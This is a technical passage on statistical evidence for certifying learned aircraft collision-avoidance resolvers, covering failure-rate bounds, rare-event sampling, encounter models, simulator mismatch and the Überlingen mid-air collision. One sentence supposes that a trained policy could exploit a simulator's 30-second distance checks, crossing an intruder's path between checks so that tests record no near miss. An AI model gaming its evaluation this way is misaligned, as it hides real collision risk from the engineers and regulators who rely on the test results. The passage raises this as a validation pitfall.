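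The resolver in the running example may fail in at most 10⁻⁴ of dangerous encounters. Suppose its engineers are 90% sure that the true rate is no higher than 5 × 10⁻⁵. Before testing, the worst-case expected rate is about 0.1, because of the 10% doubt. After 800 encounters without a failure, the worst z is about 0.00135 and the formula gives:

(0.00005 × 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.00135 × 0.34 × 0.1) / (0.96 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1) ≈ 9.9 × 10⁻⁵

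This is just inside the limit. Without the prior, 800 successes would give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/800, or 0.0037, which is 37 times the limit. An expected rate and a 95% bound are different quantities, but the lower figure clearly comes mostly from the prior. If the engineers were only 50% sure, they would need about 5,600 successes.

The worst-case rate never falls below y, however many tests succeed. Engineers who will vouch only for a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ can therefore never reach 10⁻⁴ by this method. Bishop and colleagues consider this too strict and show that the limit disappears if the expert gives any nonzero probability to the system having no faults. Like Rushby's probability of imperfection, this doesn't help with a network that has already failed in tests.

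It is hard to see what would justify the 90% for a learned resolver that has no operational record or written rules for individual conflicts. If the engineers base their confidence on earlier simulations and the new tests are not separate from those, they are counting the same evidence twice.

### Evidence from staged operation

Littlewood and Strigini suggest another option, which is for an authority to set less stringent requirements for some systems when they first enter service. The authority would then be openly deciding how much risk to accept while evidence builds up.

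The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s had some of these features, as Bishop and colleagues recount. The original requirement for its protection software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, but a review found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the simpler backup system could support a stronger claim. The regulators licensed the reactor on that basis. Extensive later testing supported the one-in-1,000 figure with high confidence.

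Early operation can reveal a bad resolver. With the running example's inputs, a delivery company whose drones fly 10 million hours a year would have about 20 NMACs and two collisions in the first year if it used a resolver with a 98% success rate. With a resolver that exactly met the target, it would have one NMAC every ten years.

Confirming that a resolver is good takes much longer. After a year without an NMAC, the 95% bound is 3 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per hour, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. This is 30 times the target, so the company would need 30 such years to reach it. It also couldn't apply the result to busier airspace, because 10 million hours in quiet airspace may include few dangerous encounters. Progress is therefore better measured in encounters than in hours.

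### Sampling rare failures

Plain simulation spends most of its time on encounters that end safely. Importance sampling concentrates on the dangerous ones and then corrects for having done so:

1. Start with the encounter model, which gives the probability p(x) of each encounter x in real traffic.
2. Choose another distribution, q(x), that produces dangerous encounters more often.
3. Run N encounters drawn from q.
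4. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x), add up the weights and divide by N.

Suppose the intruder turns sharply in one encounter in 1,000, and the resolver fails in 10% of these encounters and in no others. Its true failure rate is then 10⁻⁴ per encounter. A tester who runs 10,000 encounters without oversampling the sharp turns would expect one failure and would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

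If the tester instead makes the intruder turn sharply in half of the 10,000 runs, there are 5,000 sharp turns and about 500 failures. Sharp turns are then 500 times as common as in real traffic, so each failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁴. The standard error is about 4% of that rate. Plain simulation would need more than 5 million runs to match that precision.

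The method works this well only if the tester already knows which kinds of encounter cause failures. Suppose the resolver also fails whenever an intruder overtakes very slowly, which happens in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁴. The reweighted test includes only 5,000 ordinary encounters, and there is a 61% chance that none of them is a slow overtake. If none is, the estimate stays near 10⁻⁴, half the true rate, with a reported error of 4%.

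Reweighting also weakens the bound on failures that nobody has found. If the 5,000 ordinary encounters contain no failures, the bound on their failure rate is 6 × 10⁻⁴. With 10,000 plain runs, nearly all of them ordinary, the bound would have been 3 × 10⁻⁴. If some kind of encounter has zero probability under q, no number of runs will reveal a failure there.

The cross-entropy method, described in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), searches for a good q automatically. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as bell curves, and starts with one close to the encounter model. After each batch of simulations, the algorithm weights the failures by p/q and fits a new distribution from the family to them. For example, if two intruders turning at 2 and 3 degrees per second caused failures with weights of 0.5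 and 0.1, the new bell curve would be centred at (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.6 ≈ 2.2 degrees per second. The algorithm then draws the next batch from the new distribution and repeats the process.

If no run in a batch fails, the estimated failure rate is zero and the algorithm may never find a good curve. One remedy is to start with a looser definition of failure, for example by fitting the curve to the closest 10% of passes, and then tighten the threshold until only NMACs count. But a single bell curve can fit the failures during left turns and miss those during right turns.

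Subset simulation divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁴ becomes four steps of one in ten. Mishra, Maskell and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation*, used it to estimate the chance that two aircraft would pass within 500 ft of each other, which is how they define a conflict. The procedure is:

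1. Simulate 100 random encounters and rank them by miss distance.
2. Keep the closest ten. The largest miss distance among them becomes the new threshold.
3. Make small random changes to each of the ten, keeping only changes that stay within the threshold, until there are 100 encounters again.
4. Repeat until more than ten encounters in a batch are conflicts. Multiply the share of conflicts in that batch by 0.1 for each threshold passed.

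For two aircraft passing head-on with a lateral separation of 1,000 m, the algorithm passed four thresholds, and about half of the simulations in the final batch produced conflicts. The estimated conflict probability was 0.52 × 10⁻⁴, from 500 simulations. Running 500 ordinary simulations would have only about a 3% chance of producing any conflicts. Mishra and colleagues report that the method can reduce the number of simulations by a factor of ten or more.

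Their estimate may be too high, however. In a simple demonstration, they estimated how often random points would land in a small circle. Subset simulation gave 0.02, and 100,000 plain samples gave 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The likely reason is that, when their algorithm makes small changes, it favours points near the circle's centre instead of following the original distribution. Their aircraft version similarly favours close passes.

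Even a correct version relies on near misses leading towards collisions. A neural network can switch from a left turn to a right turn after a tiny change in its input. If the network fails only in a narrow band of otherwise safe encounters, the closest passes elsewhere don't show where that band is.

### A test with delivery drones

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, published in November 2026 by Callari, Kamon and colleagues at Amazon Prime Air, compares two ways for a drone to dodge a crewed aircraft as a last resort. It reports induced collisions and confidence bounds separately for each type of intruder. Neither method is a learned policy, but the same statistics would apply to a neural network.

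The drone detects intruders less than 1 km away, so it has only seconds to act. It makes a single sidestep to the edge of a tube of 30 m radius around its route and begins to return after 20 seconds, keeping its forward speed throughout. The policy decides only the direction of the sidestep:

- The point policy, "Away from CPA" in the paper, steers directly away from the intruder's predicted position at closest approach.
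- The plane policy, "Away from Plane of Danger", allows for errors in that prediction. Cameras measure an intruder's direction well but its distance poorly, so its possible positions at closest approach lie near the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight. The drone moves at right angles to this plane, away from the side where it expects the intruder.

Callari and colleagues simulated 10,000 encounters with each policy and repeated them with no avoiding manoeuvre. The simulator included a model of the flight controller of Amazon's MK30 drone and a statistical model of its detection software. They counted a collision when an aircraft entered a cylinder 7 m in radius and 7 m high around the drone. For balloons they used a sphere of 17.5 m radius.

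The table lists unresolved collisions first and induced collisions second, with the 95% bound on each risk ratio in brackets.

| Intruder | Encounters | Collisions without a manoeuvre | Point policy: collisions | Point policy: risk ratio | Plane policy: collisions | Plane policy: risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 1,339 | 566 | 1 + 0 | 0.18% (0.84%) | 1 + 0 | 0.18% (0.84%) |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 2,679 | 118 | 13 + 9 | 18.6% (26.6%) | 11 + 1 | 10.2% (16.5%) |
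| Helicopters | 4,585 | 234 | 16 + 22 | 16.2% (21.3%) | 11 + 5 | 6.8% (10.4%) |
| Ultralights | 1,397 | 62 | 3 + 17 | 32.3% (46.9%) | 2 + 3 | 8.1% (17.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 980 | 33 + 48 | 8.3% (9.9%) | 25 + 9 | 3.5% (4.6%) |

The bounds follow the same rule as those for failure rates. The plane policy had five collisions with ultralights, so the bound is 10.5/62, or 17%. This is slightly too low because it treats the 62 collisions without a manoeuvre as exact, although that number also depends on chance.

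Running both policies on the same encounters makes it much easier to detect a difference between them. In 65 encounters, one policy led to a collision and the other did not, and the point policy was the one that led to the collision in 56 of these. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The overall risk ratio of 3.5% depends heavily on balloons, which are easy to avoid and account for 58% of the collisions that occur without a manoeuvre. Excluding balloons, the risk ratio is 8.0% for the plane policy and 19.3% for the point policy. Callari and colleagues didn't weight the intruder types by how common they are, and they recommend using the separate figures for other airspace.

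The point policy induced more than half of its collisions. The plane policy induced nine collisions, about one in every 1,000 encounters that would have been safe without it. The test had roughly nine safe encounters for each dangerous one. If real traffic had 92 safe encounters for each dangerous one, and the plane policy caused collisions in the same share of them, its risk ratio would rise from 3.5% to 11.7%.

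Callari and colleagues then reduced the vertical room for the sidestep from 30 m to 15 m and ran the same encounters again. The plane policy's risk ratio rose to 12.7%, while the point policy's was 8.8%. The plane policy usually moves the drone up or down, so it lost half of its escape distance in most encounters. Its new risk ratio is nearly three times the earlier 95% bound of 4.6%, because that bound covers only chance variation within one set-up, not changes to the set-up.

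### Tests that count for less than their number

All these bounds assume independent tests. Suppose a developer designs 100 traffic layouts and runs 100 slightly different encounters in each. A weakness in one layout will tend to affect all of its runs. If the correlation between runs in the same layout is ρ and each layout has m runs, the effective number of tests is roughly:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

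If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 runs give about as much information as 200 independent runs, so a perfect score bounds the failure rate at 1.5% instead of 0.03%. A perfect score also gives no information about ρ, because there are no failures to compare, so a cautious assessor would count only the 100 layouts, which gives a bound of 3%. For the same reason, Aziz and Wei's 1,000 episodes are weak evidence about new route structures, because they come from only four layouts.

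Selecting the best network also biases the measured success rate upward. Reinforcement learning starts from random weights, so developers often train several networks and report the best. Suppose 20 networks all have a true failure rate of 2%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 encounters. The luckiest network will typically fail about 12 times, giving a measured success rate of 98.8% when the true rate is 98%.

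A perfect score can also be weaker evidence of safety when the developer has picked the best of several networks. A network with a true failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 encounters without a failure. If the developer trains 20 such networks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen network again on new encounters, or by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. The second correction raises the zero-failure bound from 3/n to 6/n, so the chosen network in the running example would need 60,000 encounters without a failure instead of 30,000.

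Retraining raises a similar problem. Daniels and Tudor write that any change to the software restarts the count, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. They compare 10,000 hours without a failure with 10,000 hours in which programmers found and repaired ten faults. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but the second is more likely to fail later.

The case for restarting the test count after a repair is especially strong for neural networks. A programmer may be able to show that a repair to an ordinary program affects only one part of it, but retraining can change every weight in a network. A network that learns to handle slow overtakes may therefore become worse at head-on encounters. If the developer trains on the encounters that the old version failed, they can no longer serve as an independent test of the new one.

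Repeating a simulated test on new encounters is fairly easy, but flight experience is harder to replace. If the delivery company retrained its resolver every month, each version would fly about 830,000 hours. A month without an NMAC would bound the rate at 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the running example, a 98% resolver has 2 × 10⁻⁶ NMACs per hour, so the company couldn't rule out even that failure rate before the next version replaced it.

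## What synthetic encounters can and cannot show

A confidence bound on the failure rate applies only to encounters like those in the test. Most developers test learned resolvers on synthetic (computer-generated) encounters, which may differ from real traffic in ways that further simulation can't reveal. A developer with 30,000 simulated successes therefore also has to show that the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

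### How programs generate encounters

The simplest generators pick each aircraft's position, heading and speed at random within set limits. Osipychev and colleagues tested their Cessna resolver on random starting conditions. This approach easily covers many situations but doesn't reproduce how often each one occurs. If the angle between two flight paths is equally likely to be anywhere from 0° to 180°, only about 1% of encounters have an angle below 2°. Such angles are far more common on an airway, where aircraft follow each other, and the velocity-obstacle method nearly always failed at them.

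An encounter model takes these frequencies from recorded traffic. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) used nine months of data from more than 120 American radars. The data include about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individual transponder codes, which usually means a controller was handling them. A first filter found 5.2 million pairs of aircraft that came near each other. Kochenderfer and colleagues then applied stricter tests and removed pairs flying under visual rules, formation flights, parallel runway approaches and encounters in special-use airspace such as military areas, leaving 411,867 encounters.

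The model describes an encounter by 16 variables, including the altitude band, each aircraft's speed, the angle between their headings and the miss distance. Two Bayesian networks connect these variables. A Bayesian network is a set of probability tables in which the probabilities for one variable depend on the values of others. The first network sets up the encounter and the second makes it evolve:

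1. The program picks an altitude band and then an airspace class. In the lowest band, 22,504 of the 197,960 recorded encounters were in Class B airspace, which surrounds the busiest airports. The program adds 1 to every count so that no entry in the tables has zero probability. The chance of Class B is then 22,505/197,964, or 11.4%.
2. It picks the other variables in the same way, using the tables that match the values it already has. Most tables give a range, such as 100 to 200 knots, and the program picks a random value within it.
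3. For each second of flight, it uses the current turn rates and vertical rates to pick the next ones.
4. It places the two aircraft so that they reach the chosen miss distance at their closest approach.

The tables preserve links between variables. If the program chose turn rate and vertical rate separately, for example, too many aircraft would climb steeply while turning hard.

This model is correlated, meaning it generates both flight paths together, because a controller may already have instructed one or both aircraft. An uncorrelated model generates each path independently and then combines them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers aircraft flying under visual flight rules that may not be in contact with a controller. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) added nine models for ultralights, gliders, balloons and airships,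 using more than 96,000 tracks. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* describes later versions, including an extended correlated model built from more than 500,000 flight hours of data and an uncorrelated one built from more than 290,000.

The 2008 correlated model has no routes or locations, never includes a third aircraft and leaves out encounters below 1,000 ft above the ground. Almost all its data come from crewed aircraft. Its encounters normally start only 40 seconds before the closest approach, when the aircraft have already lost standard separation. That suits TCAS testing, but a learned resolver in the tactical layer has to act minutes earlier. If the resolver replaced the controller, it would also change which encounters reach the last 40 seconds.

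Kochenderfer and colleagues couldn't tell which crews were responding to TCAS, so the effects of TCAS remain in the data. They expected little bias, partly because American crews rarely responded to TCAS advisories. A later European model removes these effects where a record of the advisory exists.

Synthetic encounters also omit short or gentle manoeuvres. The radars recorded each aircraft every 5 to 12 seconds, and Kochenderfer and colleagues smoothed the tracks to remove noise. The program then replaces every vertical rate below 400 ft per minute with zero. An aircraft climbing at 300 ft per minute gains 200 ft in 40 seconds, twice the vertical limit for an NMAC, but its simulated counterpart flies level.

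For new types of aircraft, such as air taxis, there may be too few tracks to build a model. Katz and colleagues write that developers must then rely on expert knowledge. Experts can say how fast an air taxi climbs, but how often two air taxis will converge on the same landing pad depends on routes and schedules that don't exist yet.

A digital twin is a simulation that reproduces an airspace in detail, including its routes and the performance of its aircraft. BluebirdDT, which NATS and its research partners are developing for en route traffic, updates every six seconds to match British radar. A twin can include the routes that encounter models leave out and can simulate half an hour of traffic instead of 50 seconds. But someone still has to supply the flights, and if they come from recordings, controllers have already removed most of the conflicts.

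Language models can also generate traffic scenarios. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) converts a sector's routes into points 20 nautical miles apart and gives a language model a written specification of the traffic. The model chooses a start time, route and speed for each aircraft. Two aircraft interact if they reach the same point at the same time or swap points. The prompt tells the model to check for unintended interactions and revise the scenario, which BluebirdDT can then run. In tests on ten invented sectors, GPT-5 was nearly perfect at keeping aircraft apart, but most models did no better than random choice when asked for a specific number of interactions.

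The method is meant for training controllers and checking changes to procedures, and it could produce the varied exercises that both require. But the user chooses how many interactions each scenario contains, so a success rate over such scenarios can't show how often a resolver would fail in ordinary traffic. The 20-mile spacing is also too coarse to specify whether two aircraft would miss each other by 100 ft or by several miles.

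### Training on synthetic data and testing on it

A network trained on synthetic encounters may learn to rely on something that is true only in the simulator, which makes it a worse resolver. When synthetic encounters are used for testing, errors in the simulator make the measured failure rate wrong, even for a resolver that never trained on synthetic data.

In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) used the same random process to generate their training and test scenarios. Two Boeing 757s fly through an invented sector at 30,000 ft, with random routes and slightly varied starting points. One network issued turns of 10° at a time, which the software combined into larger instructions. It lost separation in 1 of 100 test episodes. A second network, which chose from 37 possible actions, lost separation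 in 9. The comparison is fair because both networks faced the same kind of traffic.

Results from synthetic encounters are much weaker evidence of how either network would perform in real airspace. The networks receive directions and distances but no speeds, which they can do without because every aircraft is a 757 at the same level. A network trained this way might turn an aircraft into the path of a slower turboprop. Testing it on more 757s would not reveal this flaw or count it in the measured failure rate.

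A policy could also exploit the 30-second time steps in Li and colleagues' simulator. If the simulator checks distances only once per step, the policy can steer an aircraft across an intruder's path between checks without penalty in training, and a test in the same simulator records no NMAC.

A second simulator, written by another team, can expose flaws in the first. If the network's failure rate rises sharply in the second simulator, the network probably depends on some feature of the first. If the rate stays the same, the two simulators may still share an error, for instance because both teams used the same radar data.

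Systems other than neural networks can also overfit to a simulator. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and changes to its logic. Fresh encounters from the same model prevent developers from tuning a system to particular encounters, but developers can still tune it to the model's errors.

The algorithm learns mostly from encounters that the simulator generates often, so its remaining failures tend to lie in encounters that the simulator generates rarely or never. If those encounters are more common in real traffic, the real failure rate will be higher than the simulated one.

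### Bounding the effect of a mismatch

Let p(x) be the probability of encounter *x* in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the simulator. The total variation distance between them is:

d = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no encounters in common. It also equals the largest possible difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of encounters. The encounters in which the resolver fails are one such set, so:

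real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + d

A second bound uses M, the largest value of p(x)/q(x). If M is 3, no encounter is more than three times as common in real traffic as in the simulator. The real failure probability is the sum of p(x) over all the encounters in which the resolver fails. Since p(x) is never more than M × q(x):

real failure probability ≤ M × simulated failure probability

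This bound is useful only if M is finite. If real traffic contains an encounter that the simulator never generates, q(x) is zero for that encounter and M is infinite.

In importance sampling, the tester knows both distributions and can correct for the difference between them, but here *p* is unknown. Both bounds also require *x* to include everything random that affects the outcome, such as sensor errors and pilots' delays, and require the simulator to compute the right outcome for each *x*. If a real aircraft climbs more slowly than the simulated one, it may have extra failures that neither bound accounts for.

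In the running example, 10,000 simulated dangerous encounters without a failure give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the failure rate. If d is 10⁻³, the bound for real traffic is 1.3 × 10⁻³, and the bound on collisions becomes:

10⁻⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

That is 13 times the target. More simulation lowers only the first part of the sum, as the table shows.

| Simulated encounters without a failure | Bound on collisions per flight hour if d = 10⁻³ | Bound on collisions per flight hour if M = 3 |
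|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100,000 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.003 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A distance of 10⁻³ keeps the bound at or above 10⁻⁸, ten times the target. If the ratio is 3, the developer can meet the target by simulating 90,000 encounters without a failure instead of 30,000.

The two bounds can be combined if only a few kinds of encounter have a high ratio:

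real failure probability ≤ M × simulated failure probability + share of real encounters with a ratio above M

Suppose the ratio is at most 3 in all but 2 of every 100,000 real encounters. Even if the resolver fails in every exception, 112,500 simulated encounters without a failure are enough to meet the target. If the exceptions made up more than 1 in 10,000 real encounters, no amount of simulation would be enough.

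### Estimating the mismatch from real data

Neither bound works for the American encounter model when applied directly to individual encounters. The model sets every small vertical rate to exactly zero, a value real aircraft almost never have. Nearly all real encounters therefore have zero probability in the simulator, which makes d close to 1 and M infinite. An assessor has to group similar encounters, for instance by speed and height difference, and compare how common the groups are. The bounds then require the resolver to fail no more often in a real group than in the matching simulated group. This is a substantial assumption for a neural network, because a tiny change in input can change its advisory.

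The amount of real data also limits how small a distance anyone can demonstrate. If a kind of encounter never appears in N independent recordings, it could still make up as much as 3/N of real encounters, by the same rule as for failures. If the simulator never generates it either, it can add as much as 3/N to the distance.

At the running example's rate, 21 million flight hours would contain about 2,100 dangerous encounters if nobody intervened. A distance of 1.4 × 10⁻³ could therefore go undetected. Lowering this limit to 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 dangerous encounters, or 300 million flight hours, which is four years of the world's jet traffic. Testing the resolver directly in real traffic would take the same number of encounters, but recordings don't require any aircraft to carry the resolver. In practice the recordings would contain far fewer, because controllers resolve most dangerous encounters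 early.

Encounter models compensate for this shortage with assumptions. Few of the 411,867 recorded encounters would have become NMACs, so the model uses patterns from ordinary close encounters to generate dangerous ones. As Kochenderfer and colleagues added data, the changes in the probability tables fell below 0.0001. More data of the same kind would therefore hardly change the tables, but they could still differ from real traffic. Small errors can also accumulate over an encounter. If the modeled distribution for each one-second step were a distance of 10⁻⁴ from the true one, the distance for a 49-step encounter could reach 4.9 × 10⁻³.

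Another approach is to train a program to tell real encounters from simulated ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, so if a program is right 60% of the time in the long run, d is at least 0.2. If the distance d were 10⁻³, even a perfect program would be right only 50.05% of the time, and it would take more than a million encounters to distinguish that from guessing. If a program can't tell the two kinds of encounter apart, d may still be large, because a better program might succeed.

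Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, compare distributions one variable at a time. They work at the German Aerospace Center and used data from earlier simulations of two small networks modelled on ACAS X, one for vertical advisories and one for horizontal. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

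D = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P is the target distribution and Q is the distribution of the test data. The paper rates a divergence D below 0.05 as "excellent". If D uses the natural logarithm, a standard inequality limits the distance d between P and Q to at most √(D/2). A divergence of 0.05 therefore allows a distance of up to 0.16, about 1,600 times the failure rate that the running example permits. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 10⁻³ would require a divergence of 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. The paper's best result was a divergence of 0.0002, for the time to closest approach in the vertical data, which allows a distance of up to 0.01.

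Stefani and colleagues offer their thresholds as engineering guidance, not as limits for a collision rate. They set the target distributions by expert judgement instead of measuring real traffic. The data on height difference between the aircraft failed the check with a divergence of 1.04, because most values lay within 500 ft of zero and the target bell curve was much wider. The test data, the target curve, or both may be unrealistic.

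If a range of values contains no test data, the divergence would otherwise be infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give the range a probability of one in a million. This keeps the divergence finite, but the ratio M is still infinite in that range.

Checking one variable at a time also misses wrong combinations. Suppose half of real encounters involve a fast intruder and late detection, and the other half involve a slow intruder and early detection. A simulator that generates all four combinations equally often would match the distribution of each variable exactly, yet the distance between the real and simulated joint distributions would be 0.5.

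### Covering the operational design domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the developer of a learned system to show that its test data cover the whole operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system should work. EASA's guidance doesn't specify how to measure this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method and apply it to VerticalCAS, the network for vertical advisories. They divide each of its inputs into bins:

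| Input | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Height difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers of bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduce this number in three steps:

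1. They ignore the previous advisory and keep the intruder in level flight, which leaves 192,000 combinations.
2. They remove combinations in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to have an NMAC in the time left. In 20 seconds, an aircraft at 3,200 ft per minute covers 1,067 ft, so they drop height differences above 1,167 ft.
3. They remove combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. The final number is 76,416.

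A combination counts as covered if at least one situation in the test data falls within it. The data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. Many of the gaps are probably at larger height differences, since the companion study found that most of the data had height differences of 500 ft or less. The original simulations were not designed for coverage. The method's main output is a list of the missing combinations, which developers can turn into new tests.

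The third step removes about 76,000 combinations as non-critical, but some of them could matter. For example, if the ownship is below the intruder and descending, the aircraft are moving apart, but a wrong climb advisory from the network could cause a collision. The first step is also questionable, because the previous advisory is an input to the network and can change its decision. The data cover at most about 0.1% of all 55 million combinations.

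Even full coverage would not give a failure probability. Suppose one combination accounts for 1% of dangerous encounters, and the network fails in 5% of those. These failures alone make up 5 × 10⁻⁴ of all dangerous encounters, five times the limit in the running example. Yet the network has a 95% chance of passing a single test of that combination, after which the combination counts as covered. To calculate the overall failure rate, a developer would need to know how common each combination is and how often the network fails in it.

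Stefani and colleagues state that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also note that treating all combinations equally can direct effort towards situations that hardly ever occur.

### What real flights add

Real flights can show where a simulator is wrong, but they rarely include enough dangerous encounters to measure a low failure rate. The developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers used the results to update and validate the simulation, to learn what pilots thought of the alerts and to find problems to fix. Such tests aren't intended to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

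The developers chose the 279 encounters and included only ones in which the aircraft could stay safely apart throughout. If the encounters had instead been a random sample of dangerous ones, a perfect score would have bounded the failure rate at 1.1%.

A few hundred flights are enough to check averages. Suppose a simulator assumes that pilots take 5 seconds to respond, but in 279 test flights they take 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The standard error is only 0.12 seconds, so the assumption is clearly wrong. Rare events are much harder to check. If one pilot in 1,000 takes more than 15 seconds, there is a 76% chance that none of the 279 flights will include such a delay.

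In the nine-month operational evaluation that followed, airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa in ordinary traffic. It was mainly meant to check that the alerts were acceptable, and it led to changes in the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft. A similar programme for TCAS had found several surveillance problems and led its developers to raise the height below which it gives no alerts. Such problems can appear within months because they affect ordinary flights. But an airliner that flies ten hours a day logs only about 2,700 hours in nine months. At the running example's rate of dangerous encounters, it would have a 24% chance of meeting even one in that time.

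Monitoring continues after a system enters service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts details of the advisory and the intruder. The American TCAS Operational Performance Assessment programme collects these reports along with surveillance data on nearby aircraft. Katz and colleagues write that monitoring revealed how TCAS alerts interact with the structure of the airspace, which helped the developers of ACAS X cut unwanted alerts dramatically. The American encounter model contains no routes, so simulations with that model alone would probably have missed this interaction.

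These reports exist only when the system issues an advisory. If it misses a conflict, analysts have to find the encounter in radar records. A learned resolver would need similar reports for every decision, including decisions to do nothing.

The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year and, at the running example's rate, would have roughly 7,500 dangerous encounters in that time. Engineers could use records of all of them to check how well a simulator reproduces the common kinds. But a kind that makes up one in 10,000 encounters would have a 47% chance of not appearing all year. If the resolver always failed in that kind of encounter, those failures alone would use up the whole collision target.

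## Intruders that behave in ways the model leaves out

A simulator needs a rule for how the intruder behaves during an encounter, and real intruders can break that rule. A crew may ignore or contradict an advisory, an aircraft may follow another company's policy, position data may be false, or someone may be trying to cause a collision. If the simulator never generates these cases, a resolver can pass any number of simulated tests and still fail when one of them occurs in flight.

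### Three common models of the intruder

In the simplest model, aircraft fly straight at constant speed. TCAS uses this model to predict both flight paths, and the intruders in Li and colleagues' simulator fly that way.

ACAS X adds random accelerations, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. This covers small, unplanned changes but makes deliberate manoeuvres look very unlikely. Suppose the vertical accelerations have a standard deviation of 3 ft per second squared and are independent from one second to the next. After 10 seconds, the standard deviation of the intruder's vertical speed is about 570 ft per minute. Under the model, a level intruder then has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of descending at 2,000 ft per minute or more, whereas a pilot told by a controller to descend quickly will do so nearly every time.

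According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X models the pilot's delay in responding to an advisory as a geometric distribution, so a pilot who hasn't yet responded has the same chance of starting in every second. If the average delay were 5 seconds, about one pilot in 3,000 would still not have responded after 36 seconds. But a distribution of delays can't represent a pilot who does the opposite of the advisory.

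In multi-agent training, the intruders are usually copies of the policy being trained. The copies can come to rely on a shared convention, such as the drone farther from a merging point slowing down. If another company's drones follow the opposite convention, both aircraft may slow down or both may speed up.

### A crew that flew against its advisory

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner heading west and a Boeing 757 cargo jet heading north, both equipped with TCAS, were at 36,000 ft on crossing routes near Überlingen. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a single controller in Zurich was moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

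BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 ft. |
| 36 | The Tupolev's pilot starts down. In the same second, TCAS issues a climb advisory to the Tupolev and a descend advisory to the Boeing. |
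| 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops steepening. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 27 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes forward again, and the descent soon exceeds 2,000 ft per minute. |
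| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller is busy at the other screen. |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster. The copilot again says that it says "climb". |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft. All 71 people on board die. |

The copilot who objected had no official duties on that flight.

According to the FAA, the Tupolev's operations manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly told crews to follow the TCAS advisory. Investigators concluded that each crew had acted according to its training. The same crews would therefore probably have made the same choices in another such encounter. Independent random accelerations don't represent this kind of repeated behavior.

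Contradicting an advisory can be much worse than ignoring it. The Boeing descended 1,110 ft before the collision, so it would have passed more than 1,000 ft below the Tupolev if the Tupolev had stayed level. The Boeing crew obeyed their advisory, but they took about 14 seconds after it was issued to reach a descent of 1,500 ft per minute, rather than the five seconds the TCAS design allows.

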